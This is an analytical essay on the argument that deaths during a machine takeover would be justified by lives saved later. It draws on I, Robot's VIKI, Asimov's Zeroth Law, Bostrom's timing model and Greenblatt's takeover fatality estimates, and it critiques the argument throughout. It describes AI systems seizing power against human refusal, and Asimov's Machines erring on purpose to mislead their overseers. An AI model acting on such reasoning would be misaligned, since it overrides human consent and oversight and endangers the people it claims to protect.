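# Robot rule and the claim that its early deaths would be worth the long-run gain

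## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Robot rule is a political order in which machines, not people, make the final decisions that bind a society. According to one argument for it, many people would die while the machines took power, but those deaths would be acceptable because the safer order that followed would save more people than the takeover killed. The argument's precedents are revolutions and wars that people now approve of despite the deaths they caused. The argument is familiar from *I, Robot*, a 2004 American science fiction film in which a computer tries to put something like it into practice.

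The film takes place in Chicago in 2035. The manufacturer U.S. Robotics has put large numbers of humanoid robots on the streets to do chores for their owners. People consider them safe because every robot follows three laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Del Spooner, a police detective, distrusts the robots anyway. After a car accident, a robot saved him and left a young girl to die because it calculated that he had a 45% chance of survival and she had 11%. Spooner thinks 11% was "more than enough", and that a human being would have known that.

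When Alfred Lanning, the company's head roboticist, falls to his death from his office window, Spooner refuses to believe it was suicide. Mukerji retraces Spooner's investigation in *Why moral philosophers should watch sci-fi movies*. It leads him first to Sonny, a robot that can choose to disobey the laws, and then to VIKI (Virtual Interactive Kinetic Intelligence), the company's supercomputer. By then VIKI has ordered the other robots to seize control.

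VIKI justifies the seizure by predicting that humanity would be in danger if humans stayed in control. It tells Spooner and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin that humans have made the robots responsible for their safety, yet wage wars, poison the earth and keep inventing new ways to destroy themselves. "You cannot be trusted with your own survival", it says. Calvin objects that the takeover breaks the three laws. VIKI answers that the laws are its only guide and that "to protect humanity, some humans must be sacrificed" and some freedoms given up. The First Law protects each human being, but VIKI reads it as protecting humanity as a whole, which can permit or even require harm to individuals. Spooner, Calvin and Sonny then disable the computer, so the audience never learns whether its rule would have protected humanity.

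The philosopher Grau (2010) points out in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’* that the film does little to refute VIKI. Nothing in it casts doubt on the forecast that humanity is on a clear path to self-destruction. The robots also appear to use no more force than the takeover requires. The audience does not see them kill anyone during it, though they seem to badly hurt some of the people who resist, and one robot announces that they are trying to avoid human losses "during this transition". Yet viewers are plainly meant to cheer for Spooner, which led Grau to ask what the robots had done that was so wrong. He credits the philosopher and film critic James DiGiovanna with also raising the possibility that the audience should be rooting for the machines, in "Three Simple Rules", a July 2004 review for the *Tucson Weekly*.

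Grau remarks that VIKI sounds like a utilitarian, and a good one. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. The label fits the willingness to trade some people's losses against other people's gains. It fits the rest of the speech less well, since VIKI promises "mankind's continued existence" and has nothing to say about how happy anyone will be. A regime that kept the species alive in misery would satisfy VIKI's stated aim, while a utilitarian would have to ask whether the misery was worth it. (Grau himself ends by rejecting robots that treat people as utilitarianism would have them do.)

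The film's takeover is also much easier to accept than the one in the argument. VIKI announces a principle of sacrifice, but the film shows very little of the sacrifice. Anyone who comes away thinking that the robots had a point has approved of a takeover with injuries and curfews, not one in which many people die. VIKI's quoted speeches also don't compare the takeover to past revolutions, though a review in CITY Magazine described the new robots as "mounting a revolution" and imposing "a kind of martial law". Grau calls them "robot revolutionaries" in passing, without comparing them to any actual revolution.

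### From Čapek's robots to Asimov's Zeroth Law

The word "robot" comes from a story in which robots take over, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which premiered in Prague on 25 January 1921. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a factory whose products are biological, look entirely human and exist to work. The robots come to resent their masters, to whom they feel superior, and exterminate all but one human being. Rubin (2011), in *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility*, stresses that the people behind the factory mean well. They insist that they have made friends for humanity, and several of the motives that lead to the extermination are philanthropic.

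The argument for robot rule fails in *R.U.R.* because the takeover kills nearly everyone, leaving no later generations whose lives could outweigh the deaths. Čapek's robots give speeches about their grievances and do not claim that the takeover will benefit people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote an early book on how to make artificial intelligence friendly, considered such speeches silly because resentment of a chief is a product of human evolution, and a machine would have no reason to share it. Rubin replied that a machine about to destroy humanity, if it gave a speech at all, would more likely explain that the decision was for humanity's own good. VIKI gives a similar explanation, so the speech alone is poor evidence of what will follow.

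Isaac Asimov, whose stories supplied the film with its title and its three laws, wanted to get away from Čapek's plot. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) quotes him as having grown tired of stories in which robots "were created and destroyed their creator". From 1940 he wrote instead about machines that engineers had built with safeguards. By the end of the 1950 collection *I, Robot*, machines govern without having fought a war. In "The Evitable Conflict", set in 2052, four supercomputers called the Machines each manage the economy of one region of the earth. According to a retelling in Deseret News (2026), they have ended shortages, waste, famine and unemployment. The world government trusts them. Then they begin to make what look like mistakes, and Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, grows worried.

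*I, Robot – Movie & Asimov*, an online essay on the film and the stories, mentions lost jobs and mysterious shortages caused by the Machines' mistakes. On Clarke's reading, the Machines err on purpose so that humans will go on believing that machines are fallible and that people still have a part to play. A Machine may harm a human being only minimally, and "only to save a greater number". So by 1950 Asimov had already imagined machines that would sacrifice some people's interests to save other people's lives, though the harm was lost livelihoods rather than deaths. He was also on the machines' side. Lalami, relaying an article by Chris Suellentrop in *Slate*, notes that the humans in the book who suspect the robots nearly always turn out to be wrong, and that the film takes the opposite approach.

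Asimov made the trade explicit in 1985, when he added a Zeroth Law that ranks above the other three. It says that a robot may not injure humanity or, by doing nothing, let humanity come to harm, and the First Law applies only where it does not conflict with this one. He made the change because a robot that followed the old First Law strictly would have to protect one person even if the survival of everyone else were at stake. Clarke quotes a passage that compares a single life to a thread in a tapestry and raises the question of what one thread is "compared to the whole".

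Asimov's characters also raise the objections. As soon as a robot formulates the Zeroth Law, a human roboticist replies that humanity is an abstraction, and that one can't point to an injury to humanity as one can to a person's injury. Clarke adds that the word can mean either the set of individual human beings or something over and above them, as people sometimes speak of "the State". In the first sense, harm to humanity is just harm to people, which a robot can in principle count. In the second, a robot could in theory serve humanity while most humans did badly. A robot character raises the more practical difficulty that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties, and the Zeroth with "vague groups and probabilities".

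The film never states the Zeroth Law, and Mukerji thinks that without it VIKI cannot get from the three laws to the conclusion that a robot may sacrifice people. He therefore thinks Calvin is right to protest. He is probably correct that the wording of the laws gives no such permission. But the First Law contains two commands, not to injure people and not to stand by while they are harmed, and these conflict whenever a robot can protect some people only by hurting others. The wording does not settle which command should win. Asimov settled it in his own stories by comparing numbers ("So we go by numbers" is a line in one of them), on the grounds that finer judgements about whom to save would take too long. VIKI does the same on the scale of the species. This is a moral choice that somebody has to defend, though the film presents it as a discovery that "undeniable logic" forces on the machine.

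### The argument step by step

Stating the argument exactly requires three more terms. Baseline deaths are the preventable deaths that would continue under the existing order, such as deaths in wars. Transition deaths result from the change itself, whether from human rule to robot rule or from an old regime to a revolutionary one. In a revolution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Revolution*, people reject the authority of the existing government and try to replace it with another, doing both by forceful means outside the constitution. The entry defines "constitution" broadly, as any set of basic rules for collective decisions on which enough members of a group coordinate, so even the bargain between the generals of a junta counts. Some writers reserve "revolution" for cases that also change the type of government, as when a republic replaces a monarchy.

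VIKI's seizure of power would be a revolution even in this stronger sense, if machines can count as revolutionaries. The rise of Asimov's Machines would not be, because the world government trusts them and nobody has to overthrow it. Robot rule can therefore begin with or without a revolution. The argument matters mainly when it begins by force, since a peaceful handover might cause few deaths to excuse. Forcible and peaceful takeovers can be hard to tell apart, though. According to the encyclopedia's entry, people can try to bring down a government by disabling power grids or blocking main roads, which can kill even though it isn't violent in the way gunfire is.

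With these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. Human rule will go on killing. If people stay in charge, baseline deaths will continue, or a catastrophe will bring them all at once.
2. Robot rule would kill fewer people than human rule does, and would prevent many of the baseline deaths.
3. The transition would cost a limited number of lives.
4. Over the time that robot rule lasted, the lives it saved would outnumber the transition deaths.
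5. It is right to bring about some deaths in order to prevent a greater number.
6. People already accept such trades, as their approval of past revolutions and wars shows.

The conclusion is that a machine takeover would be right, and that people who approve of certain revolutions and wars are in no position to object to it.

Premises 1 to 4 are factual forecasts, and evidence could in principle make each of them more or less likely. Clarke points out that the probabilities in the calculations Asimov's robots make are mostly estimates that a person or machine has had to judge, and this applies to all four premises. Premise 1 also covers two different claims. The first is VIKI's prediction that humanity will destroy itself. If that is true, almost any takeover that leaves survivors would be better than none. The second is that people will keep dying at a steady rate without a takeover. This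 is far easier to document, but it would justify fewer deaths from a takeover, and it makes premise 4 depend heavily on how long the new order survives. Premises 1 to 3 do not guarantee that it will survive long enough.

Films can avoid this trouble by stipulating the facts. Mukerji, following the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, treats them as thought experiments that describe a case in detail, so that viewers can compare their reaction with what a moral theory implies. *I, Robot* tests premise 5 in this way, because it gives the audience no reason to doubt the facts and leaves only the morality to argue about. The test is not very reliable. Mukerji warns that viewers may come to favour robots like Sonny because they have grown fond of Sonny, "not because we have thought things through", and their dislike of VIKI surely influences them in the same way.

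Premise 5 is the moral premise. A utilitarian has to accept something close to it, but not the exact premise, because it is stated in terms of deaths and utilitarians judge acts by their effect on well-being. Utilitarians also hold that people should choose the best available act, whereas the argument compares robot rule only with the status quo. If another option would save as many lives with less harm, a utilitarian would reject the takeover even if the first four premises were true. People who are not utilitarians can also accept the premise. Many think that killing is sometimes permissible if it saves enough lives, but would refuse to maximise well-being in the rest of life.

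Premise 6 is partly factual and partly moral. A survey could measure whether people approve of a given revolution, and would probably find disagreement. The encyclopedia's entry describes moral responses to revolutions as "often ambivalent or deeply polarized". The moral part is the assumption that people who approve of a revolution do so because they accept losing some lives to save more. They may have other reasons. Someone who admires the American Revolution because the colonists were fighting to govern themselves has not agreed to premise 5, and would have an obvious objection to a revolution meant to stop people from governing themselves.

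## How the utilitarian calculation weighs early deaths against later lives

Premise 4 of the argument is a claim about a sum, namely that robot rule would in time save more lives than the transition cost. The simplest version of the sum needs three numbers. Call the transition deaths D, the baseline deaths that robot rule would prevent each year A, and the probability that it would work p. If the new order either works or makes no difference, it prevents p × A deaths a year on average. The break-even time is how long it must last before the deaths it prevents equal the deaths it cost:

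break-even time = D / (p × A)

In an invented example, a takeover kills 50 million people, and robot rule then has a 50% chance of preventing 2 million deaths a year. On average it prevents 1 million deaths a year, so the average total prevented equals the number killed after 50 years. After a century that total is 100 million, twice the number killed.

The average combines two very different outcomes. If robot rule works, it breaks even after only 25 years, but if it fails, 50 million people have died for nothing. Utilitarians usually weight each outcome by its probability and add them up, so a good enough result in one case can make up for a terrible one in the other.

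The formula also wrongly assumes that a failed takeover would do no harm. Suppose failure led to a regime that caused 1 million more deaths a year than human rule. With a 50% chance of failure, the average gain would drop from 1 million lives a year to 500,000, and the break-even time would double to 100 years. If that regime caused 2 million more deaths a year, the average gain would be zero and the takeover would never break even.

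A small chance of a much larger disaster can matter more than all of this. If the takeover has a 1% chance of killing everyone, about 8 billion people, that adds 80 million expected deaths to the 50 million in the original plan and raises the break-even time from 50 years to 130. To keep the added expected deaths below 5 million, the machines would have to be sure that the chance of killing everyone was under 1 in 1,600.

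The same arithmetic can favor the takeover, which is why VIKI's forecast that humanity will destroy itself helps its case so much. If human rule carries a 0.1% chance each year of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll is 8 million deaths a year. A robot government that removed this danger as well as the 2 million ordinary deaths would break even after 26 years, even with the 1% risk of extinction during the takeover. Both results are hard to trust because they depend on tiny chances of vast outcomes, which nobody can measure well.

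### Discounting later lives

The calculation so far has given a death prevented in 50 years the same weight as a death today. Economists often discount future benefits, giving them less weight the later they come. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death prevented about 23 years from now counts half as much as one prevented today, and a death prevented in 50 years counts less than a quarter as much.

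At a 3% discount rate, an endless stream of 1 million prevented deaths a year is worth 1 million divided by 0.03, or about 33 million deaths prevented today. The takeover killed 50 million people, so it never breaks even, however long robot rule lasts. The highest discount rate at which it could break even is 2%. At 1%, it breaks even after about 70 years.

Whether this is a good objection depends on the reason for discounting. One reason is pure time preference, which is caring less about something merely because it happens later. It is hard to see how someone who counts everyone equally could apply this to lives. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death now would outweigh more than 2 million deaths in 500 years, even though the victims would differ only in when they died.

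The other reason is uncertainty, which a utilitarian has to take seriously. If robot rule has the same chance of collapsing every year, that chance affects the sum just as a discount rate would. A 3% yearly chance of collapse cuts the expected number of prevented deaths to about 33 million, and a 2% chance gives exactly the 50 million needed to break even. So even if a defender of the takeover refuses to discount later lives, the expected number of prevented deaths exceeds the early deaths only if the new order is very stable.

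Refusing to discount is also awkward, because it implies that if the order really would last indefinitely, no number of transition deaths short of extinction would be too high. Even if a takeover killed 5 billion people, its gains would equal its losses after 5,000 years. Some utilitarians may accept this, but it means that the phrase "a limited number of lives" adds almost nothing to premise 3.

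### Life-years instead of deaths

Preventing a death only postpones it. If robot rule saves one person from a war at 20 and another from an accident at 79, and both live to 80, the first gains 60 years and the second gains one. Counting deaths treats these rescues as equal, so counting life-years comes closer to what a utilitarian cares about, though only if the extra years are good ones. Health economists therefore often use quality-adjusted life-years, in which a year in poor health counts for less than a year in good health.

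With life-years, the break-even time depends on who dies and who survives:

break-even time = (D × years lost per victim) / (p × A × years gained per prevented death)

If the victims of the takeover lose 40 years each and each prevented death adds 40 years, the answer in the example is still 50 years. If each prevented death adds only 10 years, because robot rule mostly helps the old, the answer rises to 200 years. If the victims lose 20 years each and the people saved are mainly children who gain 60, it falls to about 17 years. Counting years of life instead of deaths can therefore weaken or strengthen the case for a takeover.

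The utilitarian calculation implies that killing an old person is less bad than killing a young one, which many people would resist. Hospitals sometimes reason this way when they have too few organs or ventilators, but courts do not reduce a murder charge because the victim was 85.

### People who would not otherwise have existed

Including later generations in the sum is also an assumption. On the impersonal view they count, because well-being matters equally whoever has it, including people who exist only because of the choice made. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for particular people, usually those who already exist. The difference matters a great deal here because of the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous.

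Which people exist depends on who has children with whom, and when. A violent takeover on this scale would separate couples, bring others together and shift the timing of nearly every conception. After a few generations, almost no one alive would have existed under human rule. Suppose that robot rule spares a woman, born a century after the takeover, from a war that humans would have fought. If humans had stayed in charge, she would never have been born, so the takeover did not rescue her from an early death.

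On the person-affecting view, then, most of the later beneficiaries are not counted. In the invented example, suppose that at first all the prevented deaths are those of people who were alive at the takeover, and that this share falls evenly to zero over 80 years. The expected total of prevented deaths that count is then 40 million, which is less than the 50 million killed, so the takeover never breaks even, even without any discounting.

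Opponents of robot rule have reason to be careful with this reply, because it rules out later victims as well as later beneficiaries. If the machines' government made people in the 23rd century miserable, but not so miserable that they wished they had never lived, those people could not complain that the takeover had made them worse off, since they would not have existed without it. Many philosophers take cases like this as evidence that the person-affecting view, at least in its simple form, is incomplete.

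The impersonal view counts both the beneficiaries and the victims. It also counts the children whom the 50 million dead would have had as a loss, unless other people have more children to make up for it. Extinction would mean the loss of far more than 8 billion lives, because it would prevent every later generation from existing. A takeover with even a small risk of extinction could therefore look terrible on this view, even if it looked acceptable to someone who cares only about people now alive.

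### Bostrom's calculation for superintelligence

The most developed recent calculation of this kind about AI is in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) about when to launch AI far more capable than people. Bostrom imagines that superintelligence would cure diseases and advise people on how to avoid wars, but he does not propose that it should govern them. Nor does he discuss killing some people for the benefit of others. In his calculation, everyone alive runs the same risk that the AI will kill everybody, and the same people gain if it doesn't.

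Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day. At that rate, the 50 million deaths in the invented example equal less than ten months of ordinary mortality. He takes the person-affecting view throughout and leaves the impersonal one for future work.

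His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age of a little over 30. If the launch goes well, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if

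(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The general formula replaces life expectancies with yearly death rates and adds the quality of life. Call the death rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, and call the quality of a year of life q₀ before and q₁ after. With a constant death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by the rate, so 40 years corresponds to a rate of 2.5%. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

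x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The break-even risk depends heavily on how many years people gain. In one case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, ageing remains unsolved, people gain only 20 years, and the break-even risk falls to about 33%.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
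| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% figure therefore comes from curing ageing and has little to do with governing well. A robot government that ended wars and murders but left people to grow old would add far less than 20 years to the average life. If it added one year, the formula would give a break-even risk of 1 − 40/41, or about 2.4%. Anyone using Bostrom's large numbers to defend robot rule would have to show that the medical advances require machines to be in power, and nothing in his paper suggests that they do.

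Choosing between now and never is also artificial, because people could wait while researchers made the AI safer. In a second model Bostrom lets the risk fall over time. Waiting has a price, since about one in forty of the people now alive dies each year in the model. Suppose that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. When the risk is 50%, a year's wait takes about 5 percentage points off it, which is easily worth the price. At 10% the wait takes off only 1 point, which is not. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has dropped to about 19%. If it starts at 20%, that takes eight months, and if it starts at 50%, a little over nine years. If research makes no progress at all, waiting achieves nothing, and in this model people live longest on average if the launch happens at once, even at a risk of 95%. (A commenter who rebuilt the model found a mistake in the table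 of waiting times. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the paper gives 14.3 years, while its own formula gives about 31.4.)

The model probably overstates how many people would die during a delay. It assumes one in forty each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. It also spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are young or middle-aged and will not die for decades. If the formula uses 0.8% instead, the best moment to launch comes at a risk of roughly 6%, not 19%. That is still a great deal of risk to accept for everyone alive, but the results depend heavily on a simplification that looks harmless.

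Discounting lowers the acceptable risk too, for the same reason as in the invented example. At 3% a year, Bostrom's 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years and the 40 years about 18. The break-even risk for launching now rather than never drops from 97% to about 44%. In the paper's tables, if the risk is 50% and research cannot reduce it, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching. The effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better than life now, because impatient people then want the better life sooner.

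Bostrom also considers that people may value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. He remarks that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Allowing for this makes longer waits worthwhile but doesn't overturn his general result. The launch date that is best on average also won't suit everyone. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits people who are young and comfortable. He suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then being prepared to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, before full deployment. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

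### The objections to Bostrom's sum

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström says he thinks such caveats are not enough. He calls the restriction to the person-affecting view a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom present reckless conclusions and then disown them as mere results of a calculation. Häggström holds researchers responsible for what they choose to study first, especially when the half of the analysis they postpone concerns the survival of humanity.

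When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, several commenters also complained that it left out future generations. One argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more complicated ethical view, so it is worth knowing what follows from it. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker defence of the paper's surgery comparison, which he calls "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that it rests on one contested view.

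In the model, even a fairly mild concern for later people can cut the risk at launch by about two thirds. The commenter who rebuilt the model supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the launch then moves from eight months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy for those now alive drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to about 6%.

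Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait longer. Bostrom's timing formula can cover this case by replacing the yearly death rate with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance were 0.1% and the risk from AI fell by a tenth each year, waiting would be worthwhile until the AI risk was just under 1%. Bostrom took this impersonal view in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which showed that even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, traces the idea that existential risks carry extraordinary moral weight to that paper, and argues against it as a reason to hold AI back. One of the LessWrong commenters similarly complained that speculation about the next few million years gives almost no weight to the billions of people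 alive today.

Häggström's second objection, which would apply even if only existing people counted, is that the model adds up how long and how well people live and mostly ignores what they want. He thinks ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years, let alone 20% or 95%. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, although Bostrom's own remark about the coin flip gives it some support. Häggström anticipates the reply that people are confused and would want the gamble if they thought clearly, but he regards acting on that reply as paternalism. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

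Commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit used the surgery analogy to make a related point. He wrote that the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences and that a utilitarian planner decides when to operate. Bostrom replied that patients normally make the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That seems right about AI policy, where people could in principle read the analysis and vote. But it doesn't justify VIKI, which acts on its calculation even though people have refused.

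Other commenters thought Bostrom had left out important possibilities. One asked why the paper does not estimate the chance that ordinary biotechnology will extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom does model a steep fall in mortality from other causes and finds that it can justify longer waits, but he doesn't say how likely it is. Another objected that death is not the worst outcome, since a powerful few might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The general formula excludes this by requiring that life after a successful launch have positive quality. That exclusion would be hard to defend for robot rule, because the quality of life under the machines is in dispute.

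The objection most relevant to transition deaths starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that x can stand for either the probability that everyone dies or the expected fraction of the population that dies when superintelligence is launched. A commenter pointed out that, in the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore exactly as good as killing 97% of people for certain and letting the remaining 3% live 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but the commenter argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it, because the survivors could have children.

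Bostrom replied that the simple model "is not meant to show" that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk up to that level under the stated assumptions, and it ignores how gains and losses are distributed. He added that there may be reasons to treat "going out and killing some random subset of the human population" differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the consequences were the same by every measure in the model. Some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and a lottery that kills most people and gives the rest 1,400 years has an extremely unequal outcome.

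The break-even formula leaves out who does the killing and whether the people who die are the ones who would have gained. The second omission is the concern behind the separateness of persons. A takeover that killed 50 million people at random would give each of the world's 8 billion people about a 0.6% chance of being killed, and some of them might accept that risk for a safer life. But in a real takeover, the people most likely to die would be those who fought it, and they are the least likely to have agreed to the exchange.

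## How many people a transition to robot rule might kill

No machine has ever taken power from people, so every figure for transition deaths is conjecture. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, which is hard here because superhuman AI is "in a real sense unprecedented", as Freitas-Groff writes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). Published estimates range from almost nobody to everybody, depending largely on how the machines take over and how much weight their goals give to human welfare.

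A transition might kill no one, and it might never happen. Whitby (2000), in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, objected to writers who treat a takeover as inevitable. He pointed out that the most intelligent people have never ruled human societies, so intelligence alone would not bring machines to power. He added that these writers assume without argument that machines would want to dominate. This second point is weaker against a machine like VIKI, because a machine built to protect people could seek power for that reason alone.

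### Handovers and gradual drift

A handover that people had voted for would probably kill the fewest. If the losing side accepted the result, nobody would fight, though machines could still kill people by mistake as they took over power grids, hospitals and food distribution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert in a survey from May and June 2026 saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Respondents most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Fifty deaths would hardly affect whether the long-run gain was worth it, but a handover would put far more infrastructure under machine control, so mistakes could kill many more. A close vote could also lead to war, because a large minority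 would be ruled by machines it had rejected.

Companies and governments could also hand decisions to machines one at a time, without any vote, because machines make them faster or more cheaply. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which they trace the danger to interactions between many social systems, each "moving away from human influence and control". Even without any fighting, people would die of neglect if machines ran the economy and had no reason to spend land, energy and medicine on people with nothing to offer in return. Such deaths might come decades later and look like deaths that would have happened anyway, so it would be hard to say how many the transition had caused.

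The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research on advanced AI, says the outcomes of losing control of AI could range from the marginalisation of humanity to its extinction. It adds that the result need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. This comparison offers limited reassurance about robot rule, because computer viruses don't run farms or hospitals, as ruling robots could. The report also says that researchers have described the paths from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes".

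### A seizure of power with restrained force

The takeover in *I, Robot*, with its curfews and injuries, belongs here. Ryan Greenblatt, who published an estimate of deaths in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), thinks that real machines might also have reasons for restraint. In the comments on the *Notes* he wrote, without offering data, that coups are "surprisingly bloodless", that plotters often do best by keeping them so, and that the same applies to AI. Other commenters replied that human plotters hold back because they need a population to rule and fear sanctions if they massacre it, whereas machines would need neither subjects nor trading partners. This reply is much weaker against robot rule as its defenders imagine it, because a machine that takes power to protect people needs some people to protect, though not all of them.

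Greenblatt expects weaker machines to kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to ensure victory without doing so. A benevolent machine might therefore save more lives by waiting until it is stronger. In the invented example, robot rule saves an average of 1 million lives a year, so waiting ten years would mean 10 million more deaths. Fewer people would still die overall if the machine grew strong enough in that time to cut the deaths in the takeover from 50 million to under 40 million.

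Even a benevolent machine ruler might meet armed resistance, because people could not easily tell it from a hostile one that made the same promises. Some would fight even if they believed it, because they would rather govern themselves, and soldiers might feel bound to defend the government they served. Fighters and people caught between the two sides would die first. If the fighting cut off electricity or stopped deliveries of food and medicine, hospital patients and the poor would die next, whether or not they had resisted. An insurgency could then continue for years, with the machines imprisoning or killing those who joined.

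A machine that cared about each person would try to disarm and arrest rebels. But one that cared about humanity as a whole, as Asimov's Zeroth Law requires, might kill them to shorten the war.

### War over whether to build the machines

In the best-known forecast of a war, people do most of the killing, and they start before the machines are in charge. In *The Artilect War*, a paper from about 2008, Hugo de Garis predicts that humanity will divide over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. Cosmists want to build them, and Terrans fear that the machines would exterminate everyone. As household robots get cleverer each year, he expects political parties to form around the question, followed by assassinations of company heads and sabotage of robot factories. In his forecast, the Terrans know they can't stop the artilects once they exist, so they seize the world government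 and start to exterminate the Cosmists. The Cosmists, who expected this, strike back, and billions of people die.

De Garis gets his figure by extending a graph of deaths in three earlier wars. He puts the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million deaths, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million. That is a 50- to 100-fold rise in about 130 years. Another such rise would give between 2.5 and 10 billion deaths by the 2070s, and the upper figure is more than the number of people now alive.

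"Billions" does follow from the graph, but three wars are a poor basis for a forecast, and no war since 1945 has killed as many people as the Second World War. De Garis also cites 300 million political deaths in the 20th century, but extrapolates from 200 million in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, and reaches billions both times. He uses his theory about artilects to explain why people might fight, not to estimate how many would die, and he says that any major war late in the century would kill on the same scale.

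De Garis's evidence that people would fight is also thin. When he asks audiences at his talks whether to build artilects, the split is usually between 50/50 and 60/40 in either direction. But a show of hands doesn't measure whether people would kill over the question, and de Garis finds that most of his audience are ambivalent, as he is himself.

The forecast is more useful for the reasoning it attributes to the Terrans, who would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the lives of billions. This is premise 5 of the argument for robot rule, that it is right to bring about some deaths to prevent more, but here it justifies killing the people who want robot rule. If both sides accept the premise, each has a reason to strike first. If the Terrans then won, billions might be dead, with no robot government to save lives afterwards.

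### Greenblatt's estimate and its critics

Greenblatt estimates deaths in a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts flagrantly against its developers' intentions. He counts only cases where the AI seizes effectively all power, and excludes those where it acquires power through deals with people and mostly honors them. His figures therefore don't cover a handover of power by vote and may not cover a gradual drift into robot rule. He guesses that a takeover would kill about 50% of living people on average, or about 4 billion, with a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the subject very speculative and his notes "pretty low-effort".

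Most of the deaths in his estimate come from industrial expansion. Machines that built factories and power plants as fast as possible might boil the oceans or destroy the biosphere, killing people as a by-product. Keeping people alive would probably delay the machines by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a slight concern for people could be enough to save them.

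Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the machines would have slight concern for keeping people alive, either because they care a little themselves or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He allows a 20% chance that this would not be enough, because the machines might be impatient, race each other, or never get round to such a small priority. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that slight concern exists and is enough. He also sees a 30% chance of much stronger concern, which improves the odds of survival a little. Overall, he estimates that industrial expansion would kill about 30% of people on average and everyone in 15% of cases.

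Greenblatt adds an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction from machines that actively want to kill people or alter them in ways as bad as death. The takeover itself might kill almost nobody, or it might kill most people, for instance if the machines released a pandemic to remove opponents. On average, he expects the takeover to kill 25% of people if industrial expansion does not kill everyone. Combining all the causes, he estimates a 25% chance that everyone dies and a 75% chance that about 35% of people die, which gives an expected death toll of about 50% of people.

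VIKI would count as misaligned, since its makers never meant it to seize power, but it would have strong concern for people. With such machines, deaths from industrial expansion should mostly disappear, but deaths from the takeover would remain. Slight concern does little to prevent takeover deaths, though strong concern could reduce them greatly, according to Greenblatt. He gives no figure for strong concern, but his general average for the takeover alone is 25%, which would mean about 2 billion deaths.

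Several readers thought Greenblatt had overestimated the chance that people would survive. One commenter on the *Notes* argued that a slight preference for something doesn't mean spending a small share of the budget on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of the money on apples. In the same way, a machine might let people die to gain one more galaxy. Greenblatt answered that he meant the kind of concern that leads a machine to make small sacrifices, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on earth for a galaxy. A reader of the version on Redwood Research's site put the chance that machines would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%.

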